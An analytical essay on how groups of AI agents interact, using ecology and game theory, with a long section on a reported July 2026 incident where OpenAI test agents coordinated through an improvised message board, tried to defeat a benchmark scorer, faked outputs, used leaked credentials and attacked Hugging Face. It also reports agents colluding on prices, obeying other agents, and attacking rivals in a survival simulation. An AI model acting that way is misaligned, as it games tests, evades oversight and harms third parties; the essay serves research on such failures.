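Correlated requests add up in total demand just as correlated errors persist in a group's average estimate. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that if the choices of any two of *N* agents have correlation *ρ*, the variance of total demand is larger than for independent agents by a factor of

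*1 + (N − 1)ρ*

In the ten-block case, the average correlation is only 0.09 because most pairs of agents are in different blocks. An engineer who measured this correlation could easily dismiss it, but the formula multiplies it by 99, which makes the variance ten times as large.

With a capacity of 45, average demand is already too high, and correlation makes overloads less frequent without making the system safer. Independent agents exceed the capacity by about 5 requests per round on average. When all the agents move together, they exceed it by 55 in half the rounds and leave the resource idle in the other half, so counting overloads would miss most of the damage.

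### Competition and the minority game

Ecologists see a similar problem among animals. Members of the same species often compete hardest with one another because they need the same food in the same places. Species that differ in these needs can share a habitat more easily. Robert MacArthur found in the 1950s that five species of warbler in the same spruce forests fed mostly in different parts of the trees.

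Competition can also waste the resource. In A. J. Nicholson's experiments with blowflies, also in the 1950s, crowded larvae divided a fixed amount of meat so finely that few or none got enough to mature. Similarly, a computer that splits its time among too many jobs can finish few or none of them.

*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes the economist Brian Arthur's version of the problem, in which 100 people would like to hear Irish music at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with 60 seats. If they all use the same method and predict a quiet night, all 100 go and the prediction is wrong. When Arthur simulated customers who had different rules of thumb and each followed whichever of their own rules had worked best lately, attendance averaged about 60.

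Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two options, and those in the smaller group win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win, and nobody wins if everyone chooses the same option. A good prediction stops working once enough players use it, so competition for a limited resource rewards variety. That variety can come from agents with different beliefs, or from identical agents that each toss their own coin.

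Agents in a game like this can score more points while overloading the system more often. Mori and Johnson work through a case with three agents and a system that has room for one. If each agent asks for the place a third of the time, the system overloads in 26% of rounds. But an agent also scores a point for staying away from an overloaded system, and the expected number of winners is highest when each agent asks half the time. The system then overloads in 50% of rounds.

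### A study of diversity and scarcity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with two agents sharing a model. He chose models that a car or a medical monitor could run without an internet connection.

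In each round, an agent's model saw recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit. A program then added up the probabilities of all the digits within the capacity. The result, *q*, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition, *p*, and requested the resource with probability

*pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)*

If *q* is 0.8, an agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and asks 80% of the time. An agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and asks 20% of the time. An agent with *p* = 0.5 asks half the time, whatever the forecast. Agents that ask gain a point if demand stays within capacity and lose one if it doesn't. Agents that hold back lose a point if demand stays within capacity and gain one if it doesn't.

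Johnson compared five versions. In those with learning, agents adjusted their dispositions in small steps. In the last version, agents also joined groups with similar dispositions and left groups that served them badly. He calculated the results for the first two versions and ran the others 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds each time.

| Version | Rank by overload when the resource is scarce (1 = least) |
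|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 1 |
| Different models | 2 |
| Different models, learning and groups | 3 |
| Different models and learning | 4 |
| Identical models and learning | 5 |

Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning increase overload when the resource can serve fewer than about half the agents. When it could serve more than about 60%, the populations with both diversity and learning had almost no overload.

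In populations of 15, group formation reduced overload by 12 percentage points at the lowest capacity, with room for six agents, and raised it by nine points at the highest, with room for ten.

Group sizes explain this. Seven agents usually split into two groups of three, one of followers and one that did the opposite, plus one loner. If each group moves as a block, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together. Splitting into groups therefore limits the worst surges. But even one group of three is too many for two places, while four places are enough for one group and the loner.

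The evidence that diversity is harmful is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The version with the least overload contains no language models. Its agents toss coins weighted to match the capacity, so with two places each agent asks two-sevenths of the time. Agents in the other versions have no such rule. In the learning versions, their initial dispositions average 0.5, so if their models make similar forecasts, they ask about half the time on average, whatever the capacity.

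That difference alone could produce much of the result. With two places, seven independent agents overload the system 32% of the time if each requests a place with probability 2/7, matching the capacity, and 77% of the time if each does so with probability 1/2. With five places, the ranking reverses even though diversity, learning and correlation are unchanged. Agents that match the capacity, now with probability 5/7, overload the system 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those that request a place with probability 1/2.

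Comparing the two versions with learning but no groups gives better evidence about the effect of diversity. When the resource was scarce, different models caused less overload than identical ones.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two chargers to run "identical cheap firmware". This works only if the firmware makes each car choose randomly and independently. Without randomness, identical programs that see the same information would send either all seven cars to the chargers or none.

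He also reports that some agents benefit from the failure. When the resource had one place, followers in the version with groups won 84% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 92%. But the winners in an overloaded round are the agents that stay away, so at least nine-tenths of these wins must have come from not using the resource. A hospital monitor that won mostly by staying away would rarely send its data.

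### Larger models in the same kind of game

Mori and Johnson had larger commercial models play a similar game in groups of three or four that knew the capacity but could not communicate. With four agents and two places, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents that each asked for a place with 50% probability would have done so in 31%.

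The researchers suggest that more capable models reason more alike and so act together more. But they acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the prompts.

The incentives offer another explanation. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own points, and asking half the time is not the best way to do that. If four agents choose independently, and none could gain by being the only one to change its strategy, each asks about 65% of the time and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. That is close to the smaller models' result, so correlation isn't needed to explain their overloads. The larger models' overload rate is higher, at 72.5%, but it conflicts with another figure in the paper if both describe the same runs. With two places, every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so a 72.5%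 rate means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model experiments with four agents in a category that averaged 21%.

Personality had a larger effect than model size. When three agents shared one place, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimists in 89%. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and they overloaded the system because they nearly always asked for the place. Three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time would overload it about as often.

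In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami let 20 agents move around and talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic has found many cases in which copies of one model make the same choice without being told to. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents could choose any project that would impress people, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw pictures, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

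Agents' tendency to make the same choices is harmless when they name folders but dangerous when they share a resource. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The near-identical agents failed together, but this doesn't show that different models would have done better. If extra requests carry no penalty and might get an agent's job accepted sooner, any agent that cares only about its own job has a reason to send more. Anthropic could separate the effects of similarity and incentives by repeating the experiment with a mixture of models, and then with one model and a small charge for each request.

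Similarity can also weaken competition that benefits customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

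A public board can keep prices high because every seller can respond when one cuts its price. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, charge 15 and serve 30 customers, making 150 each. A seller that cuts its price to 14 and attracts all 90 customers makes 360. But if the others match the cut immediately, it keeps only its 30 customers and makes 120, so it has no reason to cut.

Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same in a fiercely competitive market, where the price would be close to 10. A price that stayed well above cost would be evidence of harm, but Anthropic doesn't report the price level.

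Copies of a model can also learn to avoid interfering with each other. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws, they built tools and specialised in different types of flaw. Agents took longer to learn this when they had to write a large program together. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the changes often conflicted and the agents completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files, much as the warblers kept to different parts of a tree. Only Sonnet 5 agents did much of their work in shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

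### When diversity helps

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured the value of similarity directly by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

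| Partners | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies did best when they had to match and worst when they had to differ. They understood the task, and their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure, but they tended to choose the same obscure thing. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

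Models varied widely. When rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. An engineer can't assume that an agent will avoid a crowded server just because it can identify that as the right choice.

Randomness can partly replace diversity. The models clashed less often when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also reduced clashes but made matching harder. Even at extreme settings, the models were still worse than people at differing and better at matching.

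Diversity harms agents that need to follow one convention, such as which side of the road to use, and helps agents that need to spread out. When agents share a resource, diversity helps if it makes their requests less correlated and average demand is below capacity, but it can do harm if it also raises average demand. Suppose 100 copies of a model each independently request the resource 40% of the time. With a capacity of 55 requests, they almost never overload the system. If an operator replaces half of them with a model that requests the resource 80% of the time, the population becomes more diverse, but average demand rises to 60 and the system overloads about 84% of the time.

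Before recommending a mixture of models, an analyst should measure how often each model requests the resource at the relevant level of scarcity, and how strongly the agents' requests are correlated. If average demand is too high, the agents must make requests less often, however different they are. Different models or independent random delays may be enough if average demand is acceptable but requests arrive in surges.

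### When there is not enough to go round

These games allow an agent only to ask or wait. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents more options in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of simple creatures gathering food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a food source provides 50. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

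In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally mean that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests.

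The paper doesn't report how many trials each model had, but all the rates are multiples of one sixth, which would fit six trials. In that case, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five out of six to one out of six, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The claim that larger models are more aggressive also fits the table poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

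In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini always complied. When the route crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop is weak evidence of a survival instinct, because an agent pursuing only the treasure would also have reason to refuse if it predicted that it would die on the way.

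The experiment shows that some models will destroy a competitor over a scarce resource when the rules allow it, while others will share under the same rules. The eight models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with later ones. Anthropic's contests between agents with incompatible orders used newer models, but those agents competed over a task rather than the means to survive.

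### May's stability condition

A system can also have enough capacity on average and still fail because a small disturbance grows. Suppose two agents use the same service and each sends more requests when the other does. Left alone, each returns to its normal rate. Let *x* and *y* be how far the two agents' request rates are above normal:

*dx/dt = −x + 1.2y*

*dy/dt = −y + 1.2x*

If both agents are 10 requests above normal, each tends to fall by 10 on its own, but the other pushes it up by 12, so both keep rising. If the push per extra request were 0.8 instead of 1.2, both would return to normal. A system of two agents is stable if their influence on each other is weaker than their own tendency to recover.

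In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked what happens with many species. Many ecologists had believed that complex ecosystems were more stable, partly because MacArthur had argued in 1955 that energy could take more alternative routes through them. May imagined an ecosystem whose interactions were random, with as many helpful as harmful effects on average. As Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, explains, such a system recovers from small disturbances if

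*σ√(nc) < d*

Here *n* is the number of species, *c* is the share of possible interactions that exist, *σ* is their typical strength, and *d* is how strongly each species returns to its normal level on its own. More species, more connections or stronger interactions make stability harder to achieve.

Suppose 50 agents each respond to 20% of the others, with a typical strength of 0.3 and a *d* of 1. The left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the group is stable. With 60 agents it is 1.04, and the group is unstable. *nc* is roughly the number of others each agent responds to. If an engineer keeps that number at ten, the group can grow to thousands of agents without exceeding May's limit.

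Ecologists replied that real ecosystems are not random. More rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat more rabbits and reduce their number. In the two-agent example, this is like changing one of the two influences from 1.2 to −1.2. A disturbance then swings back and forth and dies away. The same thing happens when a controller responds to a heavy load by slowing down the agents that produce it.

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, calculated that a random ecosystem with a typical interaction strength of 0.5, a tenth of possible interactions present and a *d* of 1 becomes unstable at 40 species. Under the same conditions, one made only of predators and prey can have about 300. But they found that a more realistic food-web structure makes predator–prey systems less stable. Unlike predation, competition and mutual help tend to destabilise a large system,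 according to *Modeling biological networks* (2021).

May's condition is therefore best used as a baseline. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes it as a null model, which shows what to expect if a system has no special structure. Thorne instead proposes testing a particular network, using its actual connections and each member's own recovery rate. The test is to find a measure of the total disturbance that always shrinks. If there is one, the system returns to normal, and the rate at which the measure shrinks indicates how quickly. This approach suits engineered systems because engineers can often list their connections.

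### From ecosystems to banks and AI agents

May helped bring ecological ideas to finance. In a 2011 paper in *Nature*, he and Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, compared the banking system to an ecosystem. They warned that if all banks spread their risks in the same way, each may look safer while a collapse of the whole system becomes more likely.

In 2017 Marco Bardoscia and colleagues showed how connections between banks can amplify losses. Suppose three banks lend to one another in a loop, and each has lent 1.2 times its own capital. In a simple model, if one bank loses 10% of its capital, its lender loses 12%, the next lender loses 14.4%, and the first bank loses a further 17.3%. If the loans formed a chain, the losses would stop at the last lender. New loans can spread a bank's risk but still make the system unstable by closing a loop.

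Regulators can estimate these influences from banks' balance sheets. There seem to be no published estimates of the terms in May's condition for AI agents. The closest work is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which shows how to calculate whether and how fast a population of LLM agents returns to agreement after a small disturbance. But it tracks the shares of agents with different memories, not how strongly one agent affects another.

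Researchers could estimate May's *c* and *σ* by making one agent send 10% more requests for a minute, recording how much every other agent's rate changes, and repeating this for a sample of agents. They could estimate *d* by disturbing one agent while holding the others at their normal rates, and timing its recovery. The estimates would apply only to small disturbances, because an agent that ignores a short delay may change its whole plan after a long one.

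Copies of one model would also break May's assumption that influences are random and cancel out on average. Suppose *d* is 1 and each of 50 agents responds to ten others, which all push it in the same direction with a strength of 0.15. The ten pushes add up to 1.5, which is more than *d*, so a disturbance that affects all the agents grows. May's formula would wrongly predict stability, because it gives 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47.

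## Analysing a real case: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and intended each agent to work alone. But many found a way to leave messages for one another, and the attack grew out of their joint efforts to cheat on the test.

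On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

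### What the investigators found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 7. About 1,200 of them, or at most 6%, used the main message board, which they improvised inside a shared software service. By July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

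Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours, 76 had. This slowdown suggests that only a small pool of agents could find the board, because growth should have sped up if it had been spreading freely among tens of thousands of agents. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11.

Participation in the attack rose much more suddenly. Early on July 11, when about 20% of the agents on the board were involved, one of them reported a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Another repeated the method and posted its results, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Around 01:30 the next morning, many agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

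Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but many of the others had probably stopped running before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

To find out what the agents were trying to achieve, Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results in detail.

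| What the agent's reasoning mentioned | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer, the program that would mark its work | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning favours | 21 |

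About 60 agents focused mainly on the scorer, and about 30 focused mainly on solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI and the Cooperative AI Foundation both describe the aim as finding answers, which fits the smaller group better.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so any of them could have submitted a generated answer and passed.

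Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist. They had inferred that it existed from the same research paper about the test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether the answer had passed. As with the correlated errors in financial markets, adding more agents did not correct the mistake.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but nearly all came from agents that had used the board, so they could not compare those agents with ones that never found it. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI had excluded how training produced the behaviour from their remit. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it was misleading them. The agents had faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, although the fakes the investigators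 found were small, obvious tests.

### Conformity

If agents joined the attack because others had, an agent's chance of joining should rise with the number of peers it sees attacking, even when nothing else changes. Some of the agents' reasoning fits this explanation. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

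The timing fits the conformity model less well. In that model, a group with no leaning of its own can't go from 20% to 90% through conformity alone, because conformity would pull the 20% toward the majority. The jump came after news that an attack could work, which gave each agent a reason to join regardless of what its peers did. Conformity may then have brought in agents that would otherwise have held back.

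The majority that agents saw on the board probably also looked larger than it was. Agents that attacked posted about it, while agents that decided against it had little reason to post. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. If a third of the agents had done the same without posting, the board could still have looked almost unanimous.

Agents also sometimes influenced one another towards restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

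The table of motives has no category for joining because others had joined, so it can't show how common conformity was. It does have a category for helping peers, but an agent can have either motive without the other.

### Shared traces

If the messages on the board drove the attack, agents that arrived later should have joined in sooner after arriving, because they found more to build on. Agents that reached the board once the attack was under way did join it very quickly.

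Agents also copied habits they found there. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board too cluttered and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. Other agents began to use this second mailbox, and some copied the idea. By July 13, Wijk and colleagues counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

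But traces don't explain how the board began. Agents had used an earlier version of the service to exchange messages since May. OpenAI replaced it on July 6, which erased those messages, but agents had a new board two days later. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had been using another board for about five hours. As with the German wiki, agents may have learned in training where to look.

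### Training to work in teams

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which each take on part of a task, and to exchange messages through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training also taught the models behaviour it did not intend. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

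Agents trained this way might take orders from others that have no authority over them, and many did. One coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test. One promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it seems to have gone ahead. It had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective."

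The agents that volunteered for these sacrifices often had little to lose, though. Many thought they had already failed because they had seen the answer to their task, and others had almost used up their budgets. An agent that expects to fail anyway may help others without being especially obedient.

The best test would compare the model with a version that had no team training, but nobody has published such a comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate through public code repositories during a different test. Either team training is unnecessary for this behaviour or Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. The foundation thinks similar training is likely but says this needs confirming.

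### The same model facing the same task

Copies of one model may also behave alike without influencing one another. If so, they should invent the same things separately and misbehave most where the task itself encourages it. Good evidence supports both predictions. Agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, invented mailboxes twice, and seem to have found ways to fake outputs at least three times before one agent's method spread.

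The agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. ExploitGym's designers had accidentally included many tasks that are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

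A shared model could explain why nearly every agent joined the attack. If each copy has a 90% chance of joining when it reads that an attack works, about 90% will join even if each reads the report in isolation. Strong conformity can produce the same figure. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the report the same and vary how many peers appear to have joined.

### Misconduct before contact

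Agents probably found the board only after they had started looking for a way to cheat, so their misconduct may not have come from contact with other agents.

Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 agents start looking for a way to cheat, and 600 of them find a message board. Another 90 agents, from the 9,000 who aren't looking for a way to cheat, find it by accident. Then 87% of the agents on the board are looking for a way to cheat, compared with about 4% of the rest, even if no agent on the board has influenced another.

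OpenAI's training records suggest that individual misconduct came first. On May 13, an agent that could not find a file it needed searched Hugging Face for it, using login details that someone had accidentally made public. OpenAI attributes this to the agent's own reasoning about where the file might be. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to break into off-limits systems became more common during training that contributed to the main model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards.

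But an agent that cares only about cheating on its own task has no reason to leave detailed notes for a successor or spend its last hours running experiments for others. Contact also gave agents methods and login details they had lacked. So the best explanation is that training and impossible tasks led agents to cheat, and the board turned their separate attempts into a joint project. It is still unclear why nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack, since conformity, obedience and a shared reaction to the same news could each explain it.

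### Whether the group added capability

Anthropic's 45 coordinating agents found about as many security flaws as independent agents did using the same number of tokens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, each independent agent searched a different section of the code, and one count included only flaws in those sections, which made the comparison fairer.

We can learn little about speed from that result. Forty-five agents working for one day use about as many tokens as one agent working for 45 days, but they leave a defender only a day to respond. In the real attack, OpenAI's agents went from their first foothold to control over several of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

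A search for separate flaws is also easy to divide up, whereas an attack may need several discoveries in sequence. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of working out each step. An agent working alone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, so the chance that at least one of 100 such agents succeeds is about 0.1%. If the 100 agents share what they find, they are almost certain to complete the attack. This assumes that the agents fail independently. If they all have the same blind spot, they can all get stuck at the same step.

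Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. The clearest example is how the agents learned about the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer works by submitting. But several agents left behind programs that reported on the scorer to the board after the agents themselves had stopped, which could help only the other agents.

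Working together also wasted effort. Agents overwrote one another's work and spread confident but wrong theories about when their computers would reset. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives". That may be true of the break-in, but by July 13 the agents still had not found a general way to fool the scorer, which was the main purpose of the attack.

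There is good evidence that the board helped with particular steps, but no good estimate of how much it helped overall. A fair test of the overall effect would give two sets of agents the same tasks, time and number of tokens, and let only one set communicate.

### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. It attributes this tendency to three processes, which it calls formation, drift and selection. It acknowledges that the evidence from this attack is mixed.

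Formation concerns which agents start groups. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and seek help. OpenAI's agents mostly sought help after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were too hard or impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. The foundation expects this to change as agents become more capable and get stuck only on harder goals. That is plausible for difficult tasks, but more capable agents will still get stuck on broken ones. If 200 of 1,000 agents have broken tasks and ten have very ambitious goals, about 95% of those that get stuck will have ordinary goals.

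Drift happens inside a group. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, more ambitious goals may spread further because agents that hold them try harder to influence others. In this case, the agents' methods became much more ambitious within days, going from asking for help with individual tasks to attacking another company, but their goal was still to pass the same test. Two-thirds of the agents in the table showed an interest in infrastructure or login details, which could have been an early sign of a wider goal or just a means to the original one.

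The foundation gives an example of selection favouring goals that survive attempts to stop the group: OpenAI erased the original message board without detecting it, and agents later set up another. According to OpenAI, however, staff had noticed message-board activity in late May and again on June 27, although the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see how significant it was. Erasing the messages also did not favour agents with persistent goals over agents without them, so it was not selection in the biological sense.

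Training is a more convincing example. The main model was in training while agents were using the earlier board, and OpenAI says that the training reinforced improvised communication. Reinforcing such communication selects for seeking help from other agents. This could make rogue groups more common, but there is no evidence yet that it makes their goals more ambitious.

### Swarm, hive, colony or tribe

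The agents used several words for the group, including "swarm", "collective" and "team". OpenAI calls it an "agent collective", while the Cooperative AI Foundation calls it a swarm. The choice of word can affect which explanation seems natural and where investigators look for a cause.

The word "swarm" conveys the number of agents and how quickly they changed direction, but it also suggests many similar individuals reacting to their neighbours without a leader. The agents in this attack planned and had a hierarchy. The investigators identified 11 especially important coordinators, and agents assigned owners to shared projects and set deadlines. Some signed their messages cryptographically so that others could not impersonate them.

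The word "colony" suggests workers that specialise and make sacrifices for a common good, which fits the agents that risked their own results. However, ant workers evolved to serve the colony, whereas these agents had separate tasks. Some hesitated or bargained, and a few offered help only in return for the same help.

"Hive" is a stronger claim if it suggests a hive mind. The agents vetoed one another's plans and complained about others that ignored instructions, and one considered keeping a method from the rest. Jørgensen and colleagues' test of collective agency is whether treating the group as one agent predicts what happens after an intervention. All 11 coordinators had stopped by early July 12, and activity fell sharply. A new coordinator was active on July 13, so the group could partly replace them. But many ordinary agents had stopped too, so the episode is a poor test of whether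 the group had a single goal.

Morris prefers the word "tribe", which emphasises loyalty, shared customs and reciprocity. It fits the way agents talked about their peers and picked up customs such as mailboxes. But it can also suggest a long common history and a rival group, and these agents had neither. Most were copies of one model and had known of one another for a few days at most.

OpenAI's term "collective" carries fewer assumptions about animals or people, but it can still make separate decisions sound like a single decision. "A group of agents" is enough for most purposes, and the analyst can say who gave instructions, who followed them and who refused.

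Another worry is that models will adopt the label "swarm". One agent described the board as a "huge distributed agent swarm" and then considered joining one of its projects. The agent had the idea in mind when it made its decision, but this doesn't show that the word influenced it. To test this, researchers could show agents the same messages and describe the senders as a swarm, as colleagues or as unrelated programs. If more agents joined when the senders were called a swarm, the label would matter. Public accounts of the attack may also enter the training data of future models, which could then learn the word along with the behaviour.

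### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

Some of the missing evidence is probably in OpenAI's records, and collecting the rest would require new experiments in a sealed copy of the test environment.

| Evidence | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| How often agents with the same tasks cheated without ever finding the board | Whether contact made misconduct more common |
| When each agent first tried to cheat, first saw the board and first joined the attack | Whether misconduct began before contact |
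| The number of agents launched for each model, task and reasoning limit | Which agents were most likely to take part |
| Tests with the same news but different numbers of peers attacking | Conformity or a shared reaction to the news |
| Tests with an empty board, a board of harmless messages and the real messages | How much the traces contributed |
| Versions of the model from before and after team training | Whether that training made agents more willing to join groups and obey them |
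| Different models on the same tasks, and the same model on tasks that are all solvable | How much depended on the model and how much on impossible tasks |

These causes can combine, so an experiment should vary more than one at a time. For example, a message from a coordinator might have little effect on an agent with a solvable task but a large effect on an agent that is stuck. An experiment with only one kind of task would miss this difference.

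OpenAI has so far withheld the exact number of agents it launched. It has also encrypted the main model and restricted access to it. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

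## Choosing and testing safeguards for groups of agents

Each explanation of the Hugging Face attack suggests a different safeguard. If agents joined because they saw others join, OpenAI could have hidden from them how many were taking part. If they cheated because their tasks were impossible, OpenAI could have removed those tasks. In general, an engineer can change how agents respond to one another, who can communicate with whom, what agents gain or lose by their behaviour, which models make up the population, and how people monitor the group.

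An engineer can make all of these changes only if one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

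The Australian report advises an organisation to work out which tier its system belongs to, decide whether to deploy it at all, and recognise which risks it can't control alone. It makes no policy recommendations and prescribes no particular safeguards, because the right safeguards depend on how likely and how serious a failure would be. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an organisation should also plan for the tier its agents could reach, because OpenAI governed every agent involved, but the agents still got out onto the internet.

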